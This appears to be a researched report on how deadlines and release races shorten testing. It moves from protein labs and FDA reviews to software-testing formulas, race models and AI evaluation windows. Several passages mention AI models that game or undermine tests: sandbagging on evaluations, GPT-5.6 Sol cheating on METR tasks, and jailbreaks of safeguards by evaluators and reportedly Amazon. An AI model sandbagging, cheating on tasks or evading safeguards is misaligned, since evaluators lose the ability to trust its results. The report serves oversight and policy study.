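Other teams often returned to these proteins and submitted better structures. Hill and Stein estimate that this recovered about 75 per cent of the quality lost to racing. The lasting damage to knowledge was therefore fairly small, but the repairs were expensive because a better structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment.

Hill and Stein give the example of a team that could produce a good structure in a year but rushes out a poor one in six months. A second team then needs a full year to produce the good one, so the structure takes 18 months of effort instead of 12. At about $120,000 per structure, they estimate that such repairs have cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion in total since 1971, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion allowing for more uncertainty in the cost per structure.

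Researchers did get usable early protein structures in return. A rough structure may be enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug takes more detail. About 35 per cent of the competing labs' structures were less detailed than a suggested threshold for drug design.

### Drug reviewers facing a deadline

A poor protein structure mostly wastes money and time, but a dangerous medicine can kill people before anyone notices the problem. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. Until 1992, the agency had no firm deadline for its reviews. A law passed that year let it charge companies fees, which paid for more staff. In return, it had to complete nine in ten reviews on time or risk losing the money. The deadline was six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others, and Congress later cut the 12-month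 deadline to ten.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examines when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. By month eight, the approval rate had dropped nearly twelvefold from its peak. There was no such peak before the law set deadlines. For other drugs, the peak moved from month 12 to month 10 when the deadline did, so the deadlines changed the timing of decisions.

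Whether the deadlines also made decisions worse is more controversial. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that 14 per cent of drugs approved near a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of other drugs. A problem counted as serious if the drug left the market or received a "black-box" warning, the most prominent kind of safety warning on a US drug label.

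### The agency's objections

The FDA disputed the study at once. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug reviews, said the agency wouldn't approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse. According to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, the agency's count showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Three FDA staff members, Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple, explained their objections in a letter to the journal.

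Carpenter conceded some of the errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* quotes him as saying that his team had omitted "four or five" black-box warnings and that the FDA had missed many too. He published his data and corrected the figures to 15 per cent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 per cent of 226 others.

Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs with serious problems among those approved near a deadline and 11 among the rest. If the first group had done as well as the second, it would have had about four. The dispute was therefore over about nine extra drugs, and moving a few from one group to the other would change the result considerably. Withdrawals are rarer still, so the FDA's failure to find a significant difference in them is weak evidence that there was none.

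The two sides also seem to have disagreed about which drugs counted as close to a deadline. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that Douglas Throckmorton, an FDA official, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. In Carpenter's corrected data, only 28 per cent were in that group. If Throckmorton was right, the drugs in the comparison group, which were not approved close to a deadline, were unusual.

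The 2012 study covered 337 drugs and a longer period, and used a two-month window before each deadline. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease the drug treated, its priority status, the year, the company's experience, and how many drugs for the disease already existed. They report odds ratios, which compare the odds of a problem in two groups and are close to a ratio of probabilities when the problem is rare. The ranges in this table come from their standard errors:

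| Later event | Odds ratio for approval near a deadline | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Withdrawal of some doses or forms | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Drugs approved near a deadline also had about 70 per cent more safety alerts. The evidence for some increase is fairly good, but the ranges are too wide for "seven times as many withdrawals" to be a reliable estimate.

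Reviewers might also approve the clear cases early and leave the doubtful ones until the last weeks. Drugs approved near the deadline would then cause more harm even if nobody had hurried. The adjustments remove some of this bias, but the data include no measure of how doubtful reviewers were about each drug.

On the other hand, the most doubtful drugs would probably miss the deadline altogether, and drugs that missed it were in the comparison group. They may have done better because the agency asked the company for more evidence. That would support the idea that extra time makes a drug safer, though some of the benefit would come from the company's work rather than the reviewers'.

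### What might have gone wrong in the last weeks

Besides deciding whether to approve a drug, reviewers settle its dose, the warnings on its label, and which patients shouldn't take it, often near the end of the review. A drug that is safe at one dose can be dangerous at another, so a rushed label could cause harm even if approving the drug was the right decision.

In a 2003 government survey that Carpenter and colleagues cite, FDA staff worried that deadlines left too little time to consult outside experts and led to hasty work on labels. The researchers found some support for this in the agency's records. Drugs under the deadline system were less likely to go before an advisory committee of outside experts than drugs reviewed without deadlines. Drugs approved just before their deadline also seemed less likely to have had a committee review than other drugs with deadlines, but the difference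 was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

These records are valuable because they cover a specific check that reviewers could skip. But Carpenter and colleagues didn't test whether the drugs that missed a committee review were the ones that later caused harm. The proposed explanation fits the late black-box warnings well, since those correct a label, but it fits withdrawals less well unless a better label would have made the drug safe enough to keep on the market.

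### Deadlines that nobody set

Later research avoids part of the dispute by looking at dates with no legal force. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia. They found that regulators gave 18.64 per cent of approvals in December, more than twice the roughly 8 per cent expected if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States but not elsewhere, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the West.

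No agency in the study had a formal target for its December output, and the FDA's financial year ends in September. Cohen, Gurun and Li think officials were trying to finish pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects in both the United States and the European Union. When the researchers compared drugs for the same disease approved in the same year, the difference was clearly significant in Europe but only marginally significant in the United States. In years when a larger share of approvals fell in December, the drugs approved that month had more reports each, as one would expect if heavier workloads led to worse reviews.

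Cohen and colleagues also tested other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and adjusting for how widely Americans used them didn't remove the difference in adverse effects. Drugs due for a decision in December had no more adverse effects than the rest, unlike those actually approved that month, which is evidence against the idea that companies timed risky applications to reach a busy reviewer.

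This makes hurry a more likely explanation, though reports of adverse effects are a rough measure. Doctors and patients leave many effects unreported, and each report is only a suspicion that the drug was to blame. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. Even the lower figure may be too high, because it assumes that whenever a drug was reported as the main suspect in a death, it caused that death.

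They also couldn't measure the lives saved when a good drug arrived sooner. If regulators are normally too cautious, a laxer review might do more good than harm. Some ways of speeding up approval may also be safe, as ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), a note from a technology think tank, argues from a newer study of the FDA. A regulator can save time by improving its procedures, without giving reviewers fewer days to do the same work.

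The link with formal deadlines is also disputed. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Schick and others as a further challenge to Carpenter's findings, though two of its authors, Lanthier and Nardinelli, also wrote the FDA's letter. Cohen and colleagues mention similar surges in output at patent offices and courts, but a surge alone doesn't show that examiners or judges decided badly.

### Which case is closer to AI safety evaluation?

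Neither field matches AI testing closely, and they differ from it in different ways:

| | Protein labs | Drug reviewers | AI safety evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of time pressure | Rivals who may publish first | A legal deadline or the calendar | The developer's release date |
| Who decides the work is ready | The team that gains by finishing first | A public agency | Usually the developer |
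| Main task | Doing an experiment | Judging evidence the company supplies | Designing, running and judging tests |
| Usual cost of a mistake | Wasted money and effort | Harm to patients | From minor faults to possible serious harm |

Drug review is more relevant than protein research to whether hurried evaluators miss dangers. It is meant to find hazards before the public is exposed to them, and the researchers counted harms that appeared after release, which are the equivalent of escaped defects in software. The protein studies have better measurements, but a low-quality protein structure is a poor proxy for a missed danger.

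A developer testing its own model has incentives closer to those of the protein labs than to those of the FDA. A lab decides for itself when its work is good enough, and it gains by finishing before its rivals. The FDA sells no drugs and can refuse approval, so its reviewers have less reason to rush and more power to resist pressure to do so. An outside AI evaluator is somewhere in between, since it gains little from an early launch but usually can't prevent one.

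Lost time may also affect AI evaluators more than drug reviewers. Before an FDA review starts, the company has usually spent five to ten years testing the drug in people, so even a rushed reviewer has the results of those trials. AI evaluators have to produce the results themselves, and may never do so if they run short of time.

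## How does the cost of delay set the length of testing?

Each extra day of testing usually finds fewer defects than the day before, and it also has a cost of delay, which is what the developer loses by not having released yet. Since the late 1970s, software engineers have had a formula for weighing the two and deciding when to stop. It shows how a release race could shorten testing even if every company's decision is sensible from its own point of view.

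### A curve for what testing finds

Goel and Okumoto proposed in 1979 that the number of defects testers can expect to have found by day *t* is

*a*(1 − *e*^(−*bt*))

*a* is the number of defects they would find if they tested forever, *b* is the rate at which they find each remaining defect, and *e* is a constant, about 2.718. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists the main assumptions: the expected total is finite, every defect is equally easy to find, and programmers fix each one instantly without adding others.

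Suppose a program has 20 defects and *b* is 0.02, so testers have about a 2 per cent chance each day of finding any given defect. (Both numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for a frontier model.)

| Days of testing | Defects found | Defects left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 18 |
| 30 | 9 | 11 |
| 180 | 19 | 1 |

The first five days find about two defects. The last five days of the six months find about 0.06.

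The early days may be less productive than this. *Improving the Testability of Object-oriented Software during Testing and Debugging Processes* (2013) describes an S-shaped alternative from 1983, for testers who get better as they go:

*a*[1 − (1 + *bt*)*e*^(−*bt*)]

If we choose *b* so that this curve also reaches 19 defects by day 180, testers find about five in 30 days and 0.2 in five days. On this curve, testers find almost nothing in a very short testing window because they are still learning how to test the product.

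### The cheapest release date

Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, explain how Goel and Okumoto turned their curve into a rule for when to release. It needs three costs:

- *c*₁ is the cost of fixing a defect before release.
- *c*₂ is the higher cost of dealing with it after release.
- *c*₃ is the cost of each day of testing, including the cost of delay.

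On day *T*, testers find defects at a rate of *abe*^(−*bT*) per day, and each one they find saves *c*₂ − *c*₁. Testing is worth continuing while the day's savings exceed *c*₃. The two are equal when

*abe*^(−*bT*)(*c*₂ − *c*₁) = *c*₃

and solving for *T* gives the cheapest release date:

*T*\* = (1/*b*) ln[*ab*(*c*₂ − *c*₁)/*c*₃]

This version assumes that users would eventually run into every defect left in the product. In the example, let a fix cost £1,000 before release and £11,000 afterwards, and let the cost of delay make up all of *c*₃:

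| Cost of delay per day | Cheapest length of testing | Defects left at release |
|---|---|---|
| £500 | 104 days | 2.5 |
| £1,000 | 69 days | 5 |
| £2,000 | 35 days | 10 |
| £4,000 | none | 20 |

Doubling the cost of delay cuts about 35 days from testing, however long the company had planned to test, and doubles the number of defects left. The 35 days come from (ln 2)/*b*, so they depend only on how fast testers find defects. A company that had planned 104 days loses a third of its testing, and one that had planned 69 loses half.

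If delay costs £4,000 a day, even the first day of testing only just pays for itself, so the cheapest choice is to do none. Testing saves money in this example only if the extra cost of an escaped defect, compared with an early fix, is more than the cost of 2.5 days of delay. For an AI company that lost $10 million with each day of delay, that threshold would be $25 million per flaw.

A race can also make it very expensive to miss one particular day. Suppose delay costs a company £1,000 a day, so it would like to test for 69 days, but a rival will launch on day 40. Releasing just before the rival would raise the company's other costs by about £10,600, because nine defects would remain instead of five. If coming second would cost more than that, the company should release before the rival. A release race may work more like this than like a steady daily loss, since customers notice who launched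 first.

The formula gives the cheapest release date for a company that knows its costs and its values of *a* and *b*. It isn't evidence that any AI company chooses its dates this way.

### Harm that the developer doesn't pay for

The company's own *c*₂ covers repairs, lost customers, legal claims and damage to its reputation. It leaves out harm to other people that costs the company nothing. If someone used a model to attack a hospital's computers, most of the loss would fall on the hospital and its patients.

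In the example, each escaped defect costs the company £10,000 more than an early fix. If it costs everyone together £40,000 more, the testing period with the lowest total cost is 139 days, which leaves about one defect, but the company still stops at 69 days with five left. A company that bears half of the harm releases at the same time as one that bears all of it but has twice the cost of delay.

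Delay affects outsiders too. Users may lose something valuable while they wait, and the company's *c*₃ only partly reflects that loss. But some of what the company loses by being late is business that goes to a rival, which is hardly a loss to society. So the right length of testing could be more or less than 139 days, but a company that ignores most of the harm it causes will probably test too little, at least where the possible harm is large.

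### Rivals who choose how careful to be

The release rule takes the cost of delay as given. In a race, that cost depends on what other companies do, because a rival that cuts its own testing makes waiting more expensive for everyone else. Formal race models try to account for this. One such model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), also assumes that safety improves with time along the same exponential curve, at a fixed rate that is equal for both players.

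*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model, which is simpler. In it, *n* teams race to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

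A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *E* if a rival's AI works, where *E* stands for enmity. When *E* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *sE*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. The gain and the loss balance when *sE*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so

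*s* = *μ*/(*En*)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams mean less safety, because each team is less likely to be the one whose recklessness matters.

The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, they give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
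|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *E* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *E* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *E* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *E* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals and greater enmity both raise the risk. Surprisingly, so does more information, because when teams know one another's capabilities, a leader with a small lead has to cut safety a lot to stay ahead. But if capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. And if capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that did not need to cut safety.

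The result about information depends on leaving luck out of the model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that the team with the highest score usually wins, but not always. Public knowledge of capabilities was then safer than private knowledge, except when a small lead made winning almost certain.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time while watching each other. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. At top speed, a company's own progress makes its profits grow at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress reduces that growth by *β*.

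What happens depends on the risk of disaster, as a rate per year:

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is the only stable outcome of the two simple strategies they compare.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)*α*, the companies may both race or both keep pace with safety research.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing is no longer stable and keeping pace is.

The lower threshold is the extra growth in profits that both companies get from racing together instead of keeping pace. With invented values of *α* = 0.3, *β* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 10 and 15 per cent a year. Two companies would therefore race at an 8 per cent annual risk of a disaster that destroys them both. The result is hopeful only in that a large enough shared danger can restrain companies without any law. Faster safety research also helps, because it lowers both thresholds.

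Fudenberg and Koh find that information has the opposite effect from the one in Armstrong's model. When companies can hide their newest AI models for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because a company that abandons it can build a lead before its rival notices. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use information only to learn how close the race is, while companies that choose repeatedly can use it to check on each other and respond.

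AI companies release many models and watch their rivals closely, so repeated choice is the more realistic assumption. It also fits the results of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, in which players reacted to their opponent's last move. But companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back only because they fear a disaster that would ruin them both, and most flaws in a released model are far less serious.

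Neither model includes testing as such. In Armstrong's model, teams choose a general level of safety, and in the newer one, safety research advances regardless of what the companies do. The models help explain why a company might cut its precautions, but we can't use them to work out how many days of testing it would give up.

### How long AI flaws take to find

There is little evidence on how the cost of delay affects the length of testing, and the reported times range from minutes to months. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing sparks safety concerns* (2025), a summary of press interviews about shortened testing, testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release and discovered some concerning capabilities only after two months.

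If that is right, any window shorter than two months would have missed those capabilities, at least with the same testers and methods. If we treat the story as a single flaw that took 60 days to find, the best estimate of *b* is 1/60, or about 0.017, close to the invented 0.02. But with only one observation, the 95 per cent range for the average time to find such a flaw runs from about 16 days to more than six years. People are also more likely to tell a reporter about a late discovery than an early one.

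There are better records of how long it takes to defeat a model's safeguards. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compares two models released six months apart. Experts looked for a way to make each model comply with a wide range of harmful requests about biology. They needed 10 minutes for the first model, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long. The institute found a way to do this in every system it had tested. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's staff later needed six hours to defeat the safeguards against hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

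The institute's figures are hours of expert work until a first success, not calendar days, but they suggest that even a one-week window is often long enough to find a serious weakness in a model's safeguards. Finding most of the weaknesses could take much longer. In the example with 20 defects, testers find the first after 2.5 days on average, since 1/(*ab*) = 2.5, but the average defect takes 50 days to find.

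Other tests need long preparation. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions it gave one leading model, and the model's score on a set of hacking tasks then rose by nearly 10 percentage points. An evaluator with only two weeks to test might have had to report the lower score. This pattern looks more like the S-shaped curve, where the first days yield little.

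Effort also varies widely between developers. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testers broke the safeguards of two models for less than $300 each and failed to break the other two. A longer search might still find weaknesses in those two. As a rule of thumb, if a search of *T* days finds nothing, the rate of discovery could be as high as 3/*T* per day (at 95 per cent confidence). After thirty days without a success, for example, the rate could still be as high as one every ten days.

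### Where the curve fails for AI

The curve is least reliable when some flaws are much harder to find than others. Suppose that ten of a model's 20 flaws take an average of ten days each to find and the other ten take 400, a 40-fold difference like the one between the institute's two models. After 60 days the testers have found about 11. In the next 30 days they find fewer than one more. Eight flaws remain, probably all of the difficult kind, but the testers could easily conclude from the slowdown that they had nearly finished.

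A test may also be unable to reveal a flaw at all, in which case *b* is zero and extra days are useless. One possible reason is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could do this when told to, but in its report on models released up to October 2025 it had seen none do so unprompted. The institute has since released a tool that ends an evaluation once the results are precise or stable enough, according to its website. This is a sensible way to save computing power, but a score can be stable because the test never triggers the ability it is meant to measure.

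AI models also have no fixed list of flaws to work through. A model may answer a request safely a thousand times and then answer it unsafely, so developers often measure the rate of failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of the model's replies would break the company's rules on harassment. Testers would need to check about 35,000 replies to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such failure. For a failure that happens once in ten million replies, they would need to check 30 million.

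The list can grow after release too. Users build better tools around a model, as the institute did in its two weeks of work, and so discover abilities it didn't seem to have. Fixes are also less final than the curve implies. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after the institute defeated them, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

Finally, the curve measures testing in days, but what matters is how much testing people and computers do in that time. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a standard AI chip, to search automatically for ways round GPT-5.6's safeguards. That would take one chip 80 years, but 10,000 chips could do it in about three days. Adding people can help similarly, as it did for the students who tested a text editor under time pressure.

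In the release formula, faster testing can fully offset a higher cost of delay. Suppose competition doubles the cost from £1,000 to £2,000 a day, and the company doubles its testing speed, raising *b* from 0.02 to 0.04, at little extra expense. The cheapest testing period falls from 69 days to 35, but the number of escaped defects stays at five, so a shorter testing period does not by itself show that testing has got worse.

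Not all testing can speed up like this. A search through millions of replies is easy to divide among machines, but a team that needs a week to design a new test, a week to debug it and a week to rerun it can't finish in a week by hiring twice as many people.

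## How have AI release schedules and testing times changed since 2022?

AI companies release major models much more often than they did in 2023. In cases with published figures, outside evaluators have mostly had between three days and three weeks to test each model. It is much less clear whether the total amount of testing has fallen. The best-known comparison, six months for GPT-4 and only days for later models, is probably between GPT-4's whole testing programme and the time individual evaluators had with the later models.

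### More models, closer together

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and its next flagship, GPT-4o, 14 months later (not counting upgraded versions of GPT-4). In the following 15 months it released o1-preview, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5, among others. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out in November 2025, GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in June, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September. The longest gap between these releases from November 2025 onward was about five months.

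Anthropic has kept a steadier pace, releasing a major model about every nine weeks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on 29 September 2025, followed by Opus 4.5 after 56 days, Opus 4.6 after another 73, Mythos Preview after another 61 and Fable 5 after another 63. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critical review of Anthropic's testing, complained that models now arrive a month or two apart and that outside testers get only days to examine them. The reviewer still expected that proper testing would have supported releasing Opus 4.6.

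Shorter gaps between releases don't have to reduce testing time, because tests of different models can overlap. But the shorter gaps are harder on outside evaluators, who have fewer people and may be working with several developers at once.

### How long evaluators had

Most of the figures in this table come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen that collects statements from developers and evaluators. Miclchen compiled it with an AI model's help and checked only some of the entries. Developers may have published figures for the entries marked "unknown".

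| Model | Release | Testing time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months, apparently for the whole effort |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About ten weeks for outside specialists; one week for OpenAI's tests of catastrophic risk |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR: 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR: about a week each |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR: 15 days |
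| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR: three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research: under a week each |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR: 10 days from first access to draft report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK institute: 8 days; US government testers: one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK institute: 3 working days; US government testers: one week |
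| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 (selected partners) | Unknown |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests for biological risks: 8 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 (selected partners), July 2026 (everyone) | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | By September 2026 (selected organisations) | UK institute: none; others unknown |
| GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | UK institute: reportedly none; others unknown |

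The six-month figure for GPT-4's testing became an early standard for comparison. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) cites it and argues that testing time should grow as models become riskier or harder to evaluate. But the figure seems to cover the whole period from the start of testing to the launch. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, seven months before it released GPT-4, and didn't state how long any one of them had access.

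GPT-4o's testing period can fairly be described as one week or about ten, depending on which tests are counted. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside specialists had access to the model from early March 2024, about ten weeks before the launch, to try to make it misbehave. They used several versions at different stages of training. OpenAI completed its formal tests for catastrophic risks in a single week.

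Following one evaluator over time is safer, and METR, a nonprofit that mainly tests how well models can carry out long tasks on their own, has the longest run of figures. These don't show a steady decline in testing time, at least up to the end of 2025. METR's testing windows grew from about a week in late 2024 and early 2025 to three weeks for GPT-5, then shrank again for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, Beth Barnes, who runs METR, said that greater access had allowed a more meaningful evaluation of GPT-5 than of earlier models.

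The UK AI Security Institute's figures look worse, with testing time falling from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6 ten weeks later, though these figures cover only two models. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues noted that some recent evaluations had been longer, but that outside evaluators were still getting "days rather than weeks".

There are fewer recorded testing windows after April 2026. One reason may be that METR has changed how it works. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six reports on particular models that it produced with developers in 2025, and only two in 2026, for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5. METR also carried out two risk assessments in 2026, in February to March and August to October, that weren't tied to a single release and so don't appear in a table of testing windows.

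### Days on the calendar and days of testing

Evaluators often can't use the whole of their window. METR published a dated log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which is unusually informative:

- **4 November 2025:** METR received an early version of the model.
- **7 November:** It received another version.
- **10 November:** OpenAI answered the most important of METR's questions about how it had trained and used the model.
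- **11 November:** OpenAI told METR that the version from 7 November was final.
- **12 November:** OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version's results, and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
- **14 November:** METR sent OpenAI a draft report.

METR had about two days to collect the report's main results between the warning on 12 November and sending the draft, although it calls this a two-week evaluation. It may have added some results before the final report came out on 19 November.

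METR's staff could repeat much of the work in days because its set of 170 tasks runs without a person directing each step. Other parts were harder to speed up. METR couldn't complete a fully fair comparison with other software for running the model, and it read only a limited sample of the model's written reasoning. It blamed its computing set-up for part of the first problem and gave no reason for the second, so haste is only one possible explanation.

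Opus 4.6 is a clearer case. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people they work for, received one version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Anthropic released the model on 5 February. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected that the further experiments it needed would take significant time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

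This is close to the evidence software researchers would want, a named test that an evaluator considered and didn't finish before a release. We don't know what the test would have found, whether Apollo asked for more time, or whether another two weeks would have been enough.

More testing time may also leave the main problem unsolved. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR listed the kinds of access it had received but not how long it had to test the model. More time would not by itself have settled which estimate to use.

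### What testers and companies have said

GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a launch date limiting the time for safety tests. Three people told the *Washington Post*, in an article republished by the Sun Journal, that some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressured to rush through a new set of tests to meet a May launch date. The company's leaders had chosen the date, and before the tests began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party.

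A member of the OpenAI team responsible for the tests said that one week had been long enough to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future.

The team had also prepared for the rush by rehearsing the tests for several weeks and booking human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it agreed with senior managers that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution because it made a bad result much easier to act on.

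A company can run every planned test and still leave too little time to interpret the results. Despite the preparations, the team had to warn OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, that the group would have little time to analyse them.

The accusation broadened on 11 April 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises the report, in which eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to assess new models. Some had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

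The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* describes two further complaints about OpenAI's testing. One was that OpenAI tested earlier versions of its models rather than the ones it released, which a former technical employee called bad practice. The other was that OpenAI had promised to train models on specialised data to see how much they could then help with something like a biological weapon, but had done this only with older, less capable models. Such tests need specialists and expensive data as well as time.

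OpenAI replied that the earlier versions were nearly identical to the released ones, and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard requires the extra training, and said that it followed best practice and was open about its methods.

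Five days after the report, OpenAI (2025) published its system card for o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini. The card supports parts of both accounts. METR had worked on the models for 15 days, which is longer than "days" suggests but much shorter than six months. METR had tested earlier versions, though OpenAI says it also gave outside evaluators the final candidates.

OpenAI had already disclosed the same practice. The *o3-mini System Card* says that the company ran some tests on a nearly finished version, made small improvements afterwards, and judged that the results still applied. They may well have, but the bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that a difference between versions can force an evaluator to start again.

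In July 2026 evaluators made similar complaints to Axios about short testing windows and shared access. Axios didn't say how many had complained or which companies they meant, so we can't tell how widespread the problem was.

The evaluators' other complaints were about money, which an extra month before launch would not provide. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder test of hacking ability using serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. A single vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would have to bid against foreign governments for it.

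Anthropic has acknowledged time pressure in its own documents. It said the UK institute and Apollo did their work on Sonnet 4.5 at "fairly short notice". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 has a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure", so the company evidently thought haste could affect how much people should trust its tests.

The same document, which runs to more than 200 pages, describes Anthropic's safety evaluation of Opus 4.6 as its most comprehensive yet. Anthropic may have done more testing than ever, even though its staff felt rushed and the UK institute had three working days.

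### Releases that companies or governments held back

Not every release has been hurried. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview, its strongest model, generally available because the model's abilities had increased so much. It instead gave the model to a limited set of partners to use in defending computer systems, and planned to apply what it learned to later releases. Anthropic still gained from the publicity and from its partners' use of the model.

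Governments then began to intervene. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* gives the sequence for Fable 5:

- **9 June 2026:** Anthropic released the model to the public.
- **12 June:** The US government barred people who weren't US citizens from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic couldn't separate citizens from everyone else, so it suspended both models for all users.
- **30 June:** Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions.
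- **1 July:** Fable 5 became available again worldwide.

Amazon had reportedly found a way round the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from searching for software weaknesses. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said other public models gave attackers just as much help. It spent part of the 19 days working with the government on a system to detect and block such attempts. This extra safety work was unplanned and came after the model had been public for three days.

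On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that US officials wanted GPT-5.6 to go to a short list of trusted partners first and would approve access customer by customer. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, describes the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The limited preview began on 26 June, and Enterprise DNA's *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Out. What Safety Testing Revealed* dates the public release to 9 July.

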